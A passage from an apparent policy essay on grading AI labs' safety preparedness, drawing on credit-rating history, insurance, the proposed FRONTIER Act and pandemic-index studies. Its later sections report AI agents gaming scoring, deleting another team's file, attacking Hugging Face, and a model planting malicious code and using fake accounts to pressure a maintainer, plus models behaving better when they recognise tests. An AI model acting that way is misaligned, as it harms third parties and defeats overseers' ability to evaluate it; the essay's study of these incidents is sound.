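| Who selects and pays it? | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, for a reasonable fee | The company selects it; the bill does not specify who pays |
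| What does it test against? | Standards that the agency identifies, with methods the verifier proposes | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| What does a favourable result give the company? | Evidence in court | No separate legal benefit | No shield from lawsuits |
| Who can remove the verifier? | The agency | The agency, after a chance to respond | The Under Secretary |

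The federal test is the most ambitious and the hardest to apply. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion a year and the model passes. At 5%, the expected harm is $50 billion and it fails. Thirty lab-years without a catastrophe would be consistent with either probability.

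The test also allows a more useful model to pose more risk. Doubling the benefits in this example to $60 billion would turn the failure into a pass, even though the risk would be unchanged. A verifier would also have to estimate those benefits, although its staff are likely to be specialists in safety, not economics. In practice, most verifiers would probably judge whether a lab's precautions seemed adequate and present that judgement in the bill's terms.

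The consequences of a bad result are much clearer. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. A lab that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

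### Immunity and the power to revoke a licence

Dodd-Frank increased the liability of credit rating agencies, but the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all liability. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier for death or serious injury but not for property damage, and they would need clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. A verifier that followed the bill's requirements and the official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A negligence claim like the one the Australian councils won against S&P would therefore fail.

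Verifiers arguably need some protection from liability. A small non-profit couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and a verifier facing that liability might refuse to work or find fault with every lab. The credit agencies' refusal to let borrowers quote their ratings shows how quickly raters can withdraw. Congress could limit damages for negligence to a multiple of the verifier's fees, so that careless work would cost the verifier money without bankrupting it.

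Under the bill, a careless verifier therefore mainly risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its approved plan or used obsolete methods. The same would apply if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it.

That last ground resembles the SEC's power under Dodd-Frank to suspend an agency from rating a class of securities, based partly on sustained inaccuracy. The SEC can judge accuracy by counting defaults, but the Under Secretary might see no failures until a catastrophe, when revoking a licence would achieve little. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require a different organisation to do it.

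The bill would also stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state measures the bill targets. SB 813 might be unaffected because it places no obligation on developers.

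Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the AI bills that had left committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

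In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports mandatory audits. A lab may support them because it expects to do well under a strict system, or because it prefers a single federal system to several state ones. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence of how strict the auditors would be.

### The case for competing private verifiers

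The idea behind these measures predates the bills. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls it a "regulatory market". The government sets the safety outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government removes any regulator whose clients fall short.

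Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. As AI Frontiers summarizes the argument, legislators and officials understand frontier AI less well than the labs do and cannot update their rules fast enough. Specialist verifiers can work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve.

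Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. AI test methods become outdated quickly, so a law that named today's benchmarks would soon require tests for the wrong things.

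But competition only rewards qualities that the buyer or the licensing authority can see. If private regulators oversaw elevators, the government could count the accidents and remove a regulator whose clients had too many. There are no AI catastrophes to count, so labs can compare verifiers' prices, speed and strictness but not their accuracy. AI Frontiers objects that developers would in effect be hiring their own referees. The verifiers would compete under much the same conditions as the agencies that rated CDOs.

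Bank supervision offers some evidence on this point. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many US banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they grade the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered banks' grades about twice as often as state examiners did. A bank that could choose its examiner would therefore have reason to choose the state's. Their study supports Ball's comparison only if the government, not the lab, assigns the verifier.

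*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Congress could respond by having a central fund, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, assign licensed verifiers to labs. Verifiers could still develop rival tests, but they would no longer compete for clients.

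### Would compulsory insurance work better?

AI Frontiers proposes making labs buy liability insurance instead. Unlike a verifier paid by the hour, an insurer loses money if it misjudges a lab. The insurer can charge a risky lab more or refuse to cover it, and the premium shows outsiders how the insurer prices the risk.

Inspection by insurers has worked for more familiar dangers. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which faults mattered. Insurers of AI labs have no such record for catastrophes, though claims for ordinary cyberattacks and fraud would give them data on smaller harms.

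The policy limit also distorts which safeguards an insurer rewards. Take a lab with a $1 billion policy and three possible events, using invented probabilities:

| Damage | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.1 million |

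The insurer expects to pay $11.1 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. A safeguard that eliminated the $10 trillion event would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the insurer only $100,000. One that halved the chance of the $1 billion event would prevent $5 million of expected harm, all of which the insurer would save. An insurer that based discounts on its own expected losses would therefore offer a discount 50 times larger for the second safeguard, even though it prevents 1/200 as much expected harm.

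A larger pool of money would narrow this gap but not close it. US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site and share any costs above that, which brings the total available for an accident to roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated that the Fukushima disaster cost more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion, which even a fund several times the size of the American one could not have covered.

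The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making labs pay extra damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. A lab would then pay in advance for some of the risk of a catastrophe whose costs it could never cover, and its insurer would have a reason to care about that risk. But to set the amount, a court would have to estimate how likely the larger catastrophe had been, and nobody knows that probability.

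Lack of data also encourages a kind of rating shopping. If several insurers bid for a lab's business, the one that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest premium. It will profit every year until a large claim arrives, so its mistake will look like good judgement for a long time.

The CDO market provides a direct test, because some firms staked their own capital on the AAA tranches. This gave them a strong financial reason to judge the risk correctly, but they still got it wrong. The insurance group AIG had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage CDOs, and the US government had to commit about $180 billion to rescue it. AIG made these promises through derivatives, outside normal insurance regulation, but the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA were regulated and also suffered heavy losses on CDOs.

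Insurance is therefore a useful addition to verification for harms that insurers can pay for and learn from, but a poor replacement for it when the risk is catastrophic. A law could require both and bar the insurer from relying solely on a verifier the lab chose.

### Giving a pass less weight than a failure

A law should not relax other protections because a lab has a good preparedness grade, since nobody can yet confirm that such grades are accurate. If a pass blocks lawsuits and the lab didn't deserve it, victims lose their remedy and the lab loses one of its reasons to be careful. If a pass is only evidence, as in California, a court can still look at what the verifier checked. Under Connecticut's approach, judges will need to examine the quality of the audit behind each certificate especially closely.

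A poor grade can safely carry more legal weight if it first leads to an investigation. A lab that was failed by mistake would lose some time and money, but officials could correct the error before suspending the lab. Labs would still have a reason to seek a lenient verifier, so this works only if someone else chooses the verifier.

A rater can also limit how others use its work. Before agreeing to issue a grade, it should find out what benefits a law attaches to it, and it should refuse to certify anything it cannot test. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a verifier could honestly report which safeguards failed and what the lab should fix, but it could honestly certify that the remaining risk of catastrophe was smaller than the model's benefits only if the difference exceeded its uncertainty about both.

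## Publishing, updating and withdrawing the grade

Most readers of a grade see little besides the letter. The rater has to decide how much uncertainty to show in the letter itself, how long the grade should last and what should end it.

### Symbols and warnings

Credit rating agencies used the same letters for corporate bonds and CDOs, so investors could easily assume that the agencies understood both equally well. In *Ratings under fire*, Alexander and Ahmad quote Barney Frank, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, complaining that the agencies "told us more than they know".

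In June 2008 the SEC proposed that credit rating agencies either use different symbols for structured finance or publish a report with each structured finance rating, explaining how its methods and risks differed from those of other ratings. The SEC put the proposal off in 2009. The Dodd-Frank Act later required agencies to apply each symbol consistently to every kind of security, but still allowed separate symbols for different kinds.

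The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires rating agencies to add a symbol to structured finance grades, and the large agencies now write "(sf)" after the letters. An investor can tell from the suffix that a CDO is not a corporate bond, but not how little data supports the grade. The regulation therefore also requires an agency to state prominently how far it verified the information it received and whether historical data is limited. The agency must also show how the rating depends on its main assumptions, including correlations, and give best-case and worst-case ratings. If poor data raises serious doubt about whether a credible rating is possible, the agency must refuse to issue one or withdraw the one it has.

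People who quote a grade usually leave such warnings out. A rater of labs could include the assurance level in the grade, as in "C+, level 1", with level 0 for a grade based only on public documents.

The EU regulation also protects the company under review. The regulation originally gave the company at least 12 hours before publication to point out factual errors, and required the agency to disclose whether it had then changed the rating. A lab would need longer than 12 hours to check a technical report, but the same disclosure would help readers see whether the lab had persuaded the rater to raise the grade.

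### Capping grades when the record is short

Refusing to grade a lab leaves readers with no information, and a less careful rater may supply some. A milder option is to cap the grade, as when a credit rating agency decides that a new kind of security will get no more than an A, however well it performs in the model. If all three agencies had capped mortgage CDOs until the market had been through a fall in house prices, banks could not have sold them as AAA. If only one had, the banks would have gone to the other two.

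For labs, a rater could add a cap to the weakest-link rule, which already limits the total to the lowest critical domain:

published grade = lowest of (average grade, lowest critical grade, evidence cap)

The cap would depend on what the rater had been able to check. The values below are only an illustration.

| Rater's evidence | Highest grade |
|---|---|
| Public documents and the lab's own answers | C |
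| Level 1 audit | B- |
| Level 2 audit | B+ |

No lab could earn an A for now, because the deeper audits that might justify one are not yet feasible. The rater could also lower this cap by a full letter when a lab's newest model reaches a more dangerous level of ability than any earlier model, because the lab's record with weaker models is then a poor guide to how well its safeguards will hold.

Caps make it harder to tell labs apart. The July 2026 AI Safety Index relied mainly on public information, so the cap would have cut Anthropic's C+ to a C, the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rater should therefore publish the uncapped score as well.

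A good condition for lifting a cap is a specific result, such as no successes in 3,000 varied attacks on all of a model's safeguards together. Lifting it just because time had passed would be a mistake, since a few more years of rising house prices would not have tested the CDOs.

### The delay between warnings and downgrades in 2006 and 2007

By late 2006 all three large rating agencies had warned that subprime mortgages from 2005 and 2006 were deteriorating badly, according to Alexander and Ahmad, but most of the downgrades didn't come until July 2007 or later. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities and S&P put 612 on notice for possible downgrade. Several large hedge funds had already collapsed by then. One investor complained that the downgrades should have been gradual because the problems had built up gradually.

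A shortage of staff was one reason for the delay. A banker who sold CDOs said that banks hired away the agencies' analysts, which caused backlogs. An S&P executive agreed that turnover was high in good times, though she said the agency kept most of its senior people.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Moody's and S&P had improved their mortgage models by 2006 but had not rerun existing securities through them, so two securities with the same letter grade might have met different standards. EU law now gives a rating agency that changes its method six months to review every grade the change affects. It also requires agencies to publish proposed changes for consultation and to notify ESMA, the EU's markets regulator (European Union, 2024).

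Rating agencies also stood to lose by admitting error. Donald van Deventer, who ran Kamakura, a competing risk firm, said that senior managers had reason to avoid any new method that would lower ratings across the whole market. He had an interest in saying so, but Moody's handling of its CPDO error supports his claim.

Early in 2007, Fitch began looking at $173 billion of securities backed by 2006 subprime loans, and by the time of the article it had downgraded $18 billion of them. Its chief credit officer for Europe defended the wait, arguing that putting all $173 billion on notice of a possible downgrade and then confirming the ratings on $155 billion would have been more disruptive.

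On those figures, a general warning would have been wrong about $8.60 of securities for every $1 it was right about (155/18). Waiting was therefore better only if a missed warning cost investors less than 8.6 times as much as a false one. But the $18 billion was an early count. Moody's alone had downgraded more than 36,000 structured finance tranches by September 2008, so the true ratio was probably much lower, which favours a warning.

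A missed warning about a lab could lead to a catastrophe, while a false one would cause some embarrassment and extra work. A rater should therefore put a grade under review on early signs of trouble. S&P pointed out that only a handful of its 15,000 subprime securities had defaulted by the end of August 2007, but a rater who waits for a lab's equivalent of a default will act too late.

### What happened to the labs' pause pledges

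Labs change their promises much faster than mortgages default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, about one every five weeks. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Axios reported its grades on 7 July, the day before the latest version of Anthropic's policy took effect.

The July revision would hardly have changed a grade. It guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and it required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version. It also clarified that AI-assisted research would not cross the policy's danger threshold while overall AI progress was steady or slowing.

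The February rewrite mattered far more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

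Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the new promise is still weaker than the old one.

Other labs have made similar changes. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

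The Index's evidence included these retreats, but a reader could not have detected them from the letter grades. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the December and July editions, although one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. The new policy was more detailed in other ways, which may explain the rise. Whether the overall grade rises or falls, a rater should publish beside it a list of any major promises the lab has weakened.

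Conditional pledges also make the labs' grades depend on one another. If one company released a highly capable model without strong safeguards, neither of Anthropic's conditions for a delay would apply, and OpenAI might loosen its own standard. One release could weaken several labs' promises at once, like a common-cause failure that disables several safeguards.

### Deciding when a grade ends

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

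Many major changes occurred in the six months after the Index's cut-off. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and had paused some training for two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

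Some of the news was favourable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that in October the company finished building an automated system for attacking its own filters, almost three months early. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) then reported a training delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for slowing AI development, though he still called a general halt infeasible and undesirable. In February Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause, but in November it voluntarily slowed down, so separate grades for commitments and conduct would have moved in opposite directions.

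| Event | Example from 2026 | Rater's response |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a new level of danger | OpenAI's Astra | Suspend the grade until someone has tested the safeguards on that model |
| A lab rewrites its framework | Anthropic's February policy | Regrade every promise that changed |
| A lab makes minor edits | Anthropic's July policy | Record them and keep the grade |
| A serious incident occurs | The attack on Hugging Face | Suspend the grade and investigate |
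| A lab takes a new precaution | Anthropic's training delay | Record it, and raise the grade only after checking it |

The rater also needs a fixed expiry date, in case an event goes unnoticed. If events that should end a grade occur at random, k times a year on average, the chance that a grade is still sound after t years is:

e^(−k × t)

With four such events a year, a grade has a 37% chance of lasting three months and a 14% chance of lasting six, so a twice-yearly scorecard would usually be out of date before its next edition. The rater should count a grade's term from the date of its evidence, not from publication. A six-month grade based on the July Index's evidence would have expired on 3 December.

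Updating too often also has drawbacks. Kamakura published new default probabilities for 19,000 companies every day, whereas the agencies preferred stable grades that made borrowers easier to compare. With labs, many small movements are noise. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the July Index on a change of 0.03 points. A rater could change the letter only if a listed event occurs or the score moves a full step, about 0.3 points, from its value when the rater last set the letter.

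A sudden downgrade can do harm, because customers whose contracts require a minimum grade might have to change suppliers at short notice. Labs would also have a reason to report fewer incidents if every report led straight to a lower grade. Suspending the grade during an investigation warns readers without prejudging the result. The rater can reserve the harshest treatment for incidents that a lab concealed.

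A rater that withdraws a grade should explain why, as EU law requires of credit rating agencies. Otherwise a lab that expected a downgrade could stop cooperating and make the grade disappear. The old grade should stay on the rater's website, marked as withdrawn, with the date and the lab's part in the decision.

### A model rating statement

Northmere is an invented lab. Its average grade is a B and its lowest critical domain is a B-. The rater carried out a level 1 audit, which caps the grade at B-. Northmere's newest model is the first anywhere to reach a new level of cyberattack ability, which lowers the cap by a full letter.

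| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Grade | C-, level 1 |
| Range | B- if the safeguards work as well on the new model as on the last one; D if they share a weakness that separate tests missed |
| Coverage | The public version of the newest model and the procedure for releasing it, but no models that Northmere uses only internally |
| Assurance | The rater ran 300 attacks on the filters and read the release records. It took Northmere's count of past incidents on trust |
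| Cap | C-, because nobody has a record of controlling a model this capable. It rises to B- after 3,000 varied attacks on all the safeguards together with no success |
| History | No lab has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check this grade against past failures |
| Main assumptions | Customers use the version that the rater tested, and Northmere keeps its promise to pause, which has an exception if a rival releases a similar model |
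| Weakened promises since the last grade | Northmere no longer promises outside testing before every release |
| Evidence date | 15 January 2027 |
| Publication | 8 February 2027, after Northmere had a week to correct factual errors. The grade did not change |
| Expiry | 15 July 2027 |
| Reasons for suspension | A more dangerous model, a rewritten framework, a serious incident, or a rival's release that triggers an exception in Northmere's promises |
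| Reasons for withdrawal | Northmere misled the rater or refuses the access needed to keep the grade current, or the rater finds an error in its own method that it cannot correct within 30 days |
| Payment | Northmere paid a fixed fee before the work began |

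## Checking whether the grades predict anything

Nobody can yet compare labs' preparedness grades with what happened in a catastrophe, but researchers have made that comparison for countries. In October 2019, around the time COVID-19 began to spread, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. The index ranked 195 countries by readiness for an epidemic, with the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

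### How the Index scored countries

The Global Health Security Index scores each country from 0 to 100, using public sources. The score combines six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and a "risk environment" that includes government effectiveness and public trust. The 2021 edition has 37 indicators across these categories, and the July 2026 AI Safety Index happens to have the same number of categories and indicators. In 2019 the United States scored 83.5, the United Kingdom 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea, in last place, 16.2.

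### Comparing the scores with deaths

Early results were the opposite of what a useful index should show. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of +0.31, so countries with better scores tended to report more deaths.

Timing explains part of this. A study of 20 European countries, also called *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), repeated the comparison as the pandemic went on. The correlation was +0.52 in July 2020 and had disappeared by the end of that year. It then turned negative, reaching −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. The study compares such countries to castles that look strong because nobody has seriously attacked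 them. A lab whose models are too weak to interest attackers may look safe for the same reason.

Countries also differ in how completely they count their dead. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths per head 300 days after a country's first case. Adjusting for uncounted deaths changed this to 7% fewer, and adjusting for age as well changed it to 10% fewer. Only the last figure was even borderline significant.

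Age matters because COVID-19 mostly kills older people, and rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems at once. They started from excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number and so include COVID-19 cases that no doctor diagnosed. They then calculated:

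comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group died at the US rate

Suppose two countries each have 10,000 excess deaths. If US rates imply 5,000 deaths in the younger country and 20,000 in the older one, their ratios of actual to expected deaths are 2 and 0.5, so the older country did four times as well.

Across 183 countries, the correlation between Index scores and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, which means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries after the adjustment. The United States still did worse than its score suggested, with the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

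This result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the link using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but it disappeared when they used those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the researchers had also helped to write the Index, though they reported the unfavourable check themselves.

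*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same institute for 177 countries, but analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died and adjusted for more background conditions, including income. It reached a different conclusion, finding no meaningful association between any preparedness index and either outcome. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections.

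The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the Index's apparent success came from comparing rich countries with poorer ones. It followed 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all of them, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But among advanced economies alone, or emerging ones alone, the link was not significant in most years. Splitting the sample makes any link harder to detect, so this doesn't prove the Index is useless within each group. Still, in the European study, income per head predicted excess deaths as well as the Index did.

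A rater of labs should expect the same problem, because a well-funded lab can afford both better paperwork and better safeguards. Before claiming that a grade predicts safety, the rater should check that it predicts better than a simple measure such as the lab's revenue.

### What the Index's authors replied

The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* argued that people had misread the top score. The Index's main finding in 2019 was that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40.2. It had also recorded serious weaknesses in the United States, which ranked 175th of 195 countries for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government.

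The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the ranking. Most readers would consider 83.5 out of 100 a good mark, and the average hid the zero, much as the AI Safety Index's average hides poor grades for existential safety. A warning that every country is unprepared also gives no reason to expect the top-ranked country to do better than the one ranked fortieth.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that such indices were meant to identify gaps for governments and donors to fix, never to predict deaths. A country may need good laboratories to respond well, but having them doesn't guarantee a good response. Stoto and colleagues also object that a single death toll is a crude measure of success, because it leaves out economic disruption and differences between groups within a country.

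This defence suits a list of gaps better than a league table. A donor who pays for a laboratory expects it to save lives in at least some outbreaks, and somebody has to check whether it does. Publishing a ranking also encourages readers to expect more from the top than from the bottom. A rater of AI labs who wants only to identify gaps could publish them without ranks.

### Having a safeguard and being willing to use it

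Stoto and colleagues think the indices failed to predict outcomes largely because they did not adequately measure political leadership and trust. The United States had strong laboratories, but early rules delayed the use of new tests and states adopted different controls. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, the strongest of any item they tested. Government effectiveness belongs to the risk environment category, which was the only category still linked to lower mortality when they used the other estimates of deaths.

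A lab can also have good filters, a shutdown procedure and a skilled safety team, then override them all to meet a release date. A rater should therefore grade what a lab is able to do separately from what it is likely to do. The best evidence of what it is likely to do comes from times when caution meant giving something up, such as a delayed launch or a warning that managers ignored. Stoto and colleagues point out that countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders. A private rater doesn't have this diplomatic problem and can mark a lab down for poor leadership.

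### Testing lab grades before a catastrophe

A rater can register predictions in advance by giving an outside body a dated list of what the grades imply. Suppose a rater expects each of five high-graded labs to have a 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, and each of five low-graded labs a 50% chance. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0, so lower scores are better. If one high-graded lab and three low-graded labs have incidents, the score is:

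(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.21

A forecaster who ignored the grades and gave every lab a 30% chance would score 0.25, so the grades helped. But if one of those incidents had happened at a high-graded lab instead of a low-graded one, the rater would have scored 0.29, worse than that forecaster. To get a more reliable answer, the rater needs to register many predictions about smaller, more frequent events.

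Drills test a lab's response directly. A rater could stage the theft of a model's weights, then time how long staff take to notice, reach someone with authority and cut off access. If the manager in charge doesn't know it is a drill, the rater also learns whether they will shut down a profitable service. A lab deserves little credit for simply holding drills. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between mortality and the Global Health Security Index's indicator for exercising response plans.

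Red-team exercises, in which people attack a model's safeguards, produce more data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results from public contests in which participants attack models without knowing which model is which. In November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. A rater could check whether labs with better grades for safeguards also have lower rates of successful attacks.

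Real incidents provide unstaged response times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. That five-day gap is a measure of OpenAI's openness, but a rater would need the company's internal logs to learn how quickly it contained the agents.

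Incident counts are harder to use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, 121 of them rated severe, but nobody has verified them. Popular products also attract more reports, so the rater would have to divide each product's count by its usage.

Finally, a rater can record which commitments a lab has kept. The result depends on how the rater counts withdrawn promises, because a lab could protect a perfect record by withdrawing promises before they come due. If a lab makes 20 promises, keeps 12, breaks two and withdraws six, it has kept 86% of the promises that remained in force but only 60% of those it made. The rater should publish both figures.

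### Comparing the July grades with cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker makes a small trial possible. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they shouldn't. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such small offences matter because they are a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake.

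The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June and Gray Swan published its results in December, so the grades came before the outcome, as a fair test requires. The table covers five of the nine graded companies.

| Company | Index score, July 2026 | Cheating rate, best model | Cheating rate, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
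| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | |

The entry for Z.ai is a range because Faisal gives only the lowest and highest rates among four openly downloadable models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Z.ai as one of the developers of these models. Z.ai ranks fourth at any rate in that range.

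Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of n companies agree:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If we rank the companies by their best models, Anthropic and OpenAI swap places and the other three match the Index exactly. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.9. But ten of the 120 ways to order five companies give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, so a random order would do so 8% of the time. With five companies, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual 5% test.

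The result also depends on which model represents each company. If we use the highest rate in each row instead, Google DeepMind drops to last place and the correlation falls to 0.6. A correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

With all nine companies, the correlation would have to reach 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The squared differences in rank could then total at most 36, compared with an average of 120 for rankings in random order. If the true correlation were 0.39, as Ledesma and colleagues found for countries, a sample of nine would reach 0.70 only about 13% of the time, so a failed test would be weak evidence that the grades don't predict anything. A rater would need about 50 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, but there are only about ten frontier labs.

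Even a strong correlation between grades and cheating could have another explanation, as in comparisons of rich and poor countries. The three companies with the best grades also make the most capable models, so a ranking by capability might predict cheating just as well.

A different test reverses the order of the top two. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tasks. Three OpenAI models tried in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These were older models on different tasks, so both results could be correct. But a rater who chose the test after seeing the results could make either company look better.

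### What a rater could learn from one incident

A more serious event also occurred during the institute's tests in July 2026. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations". One agent faked identities to plant malware, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

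A rater should first look at the test conditions. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about what the model tends to do than about how well Anthropic protects its customers. It also shows that a rater needs to check the tester's containment as well as the lab's.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A rater who gave Anthropic credit for its models' good answers to ethical questions should reconsider, since this model could recognise harm and still cause it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

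As with near misses, closer checking finds more incidents, so this incident doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI are more dangerous than companies with none on record. Similarly, countries with good surveillance looked worse in early 2020 partly because they counted more of their deaths. One incident can disprove a claim that such behaviour never occurs, but it can't show how often it does.

### When labs improve the measured items and little else

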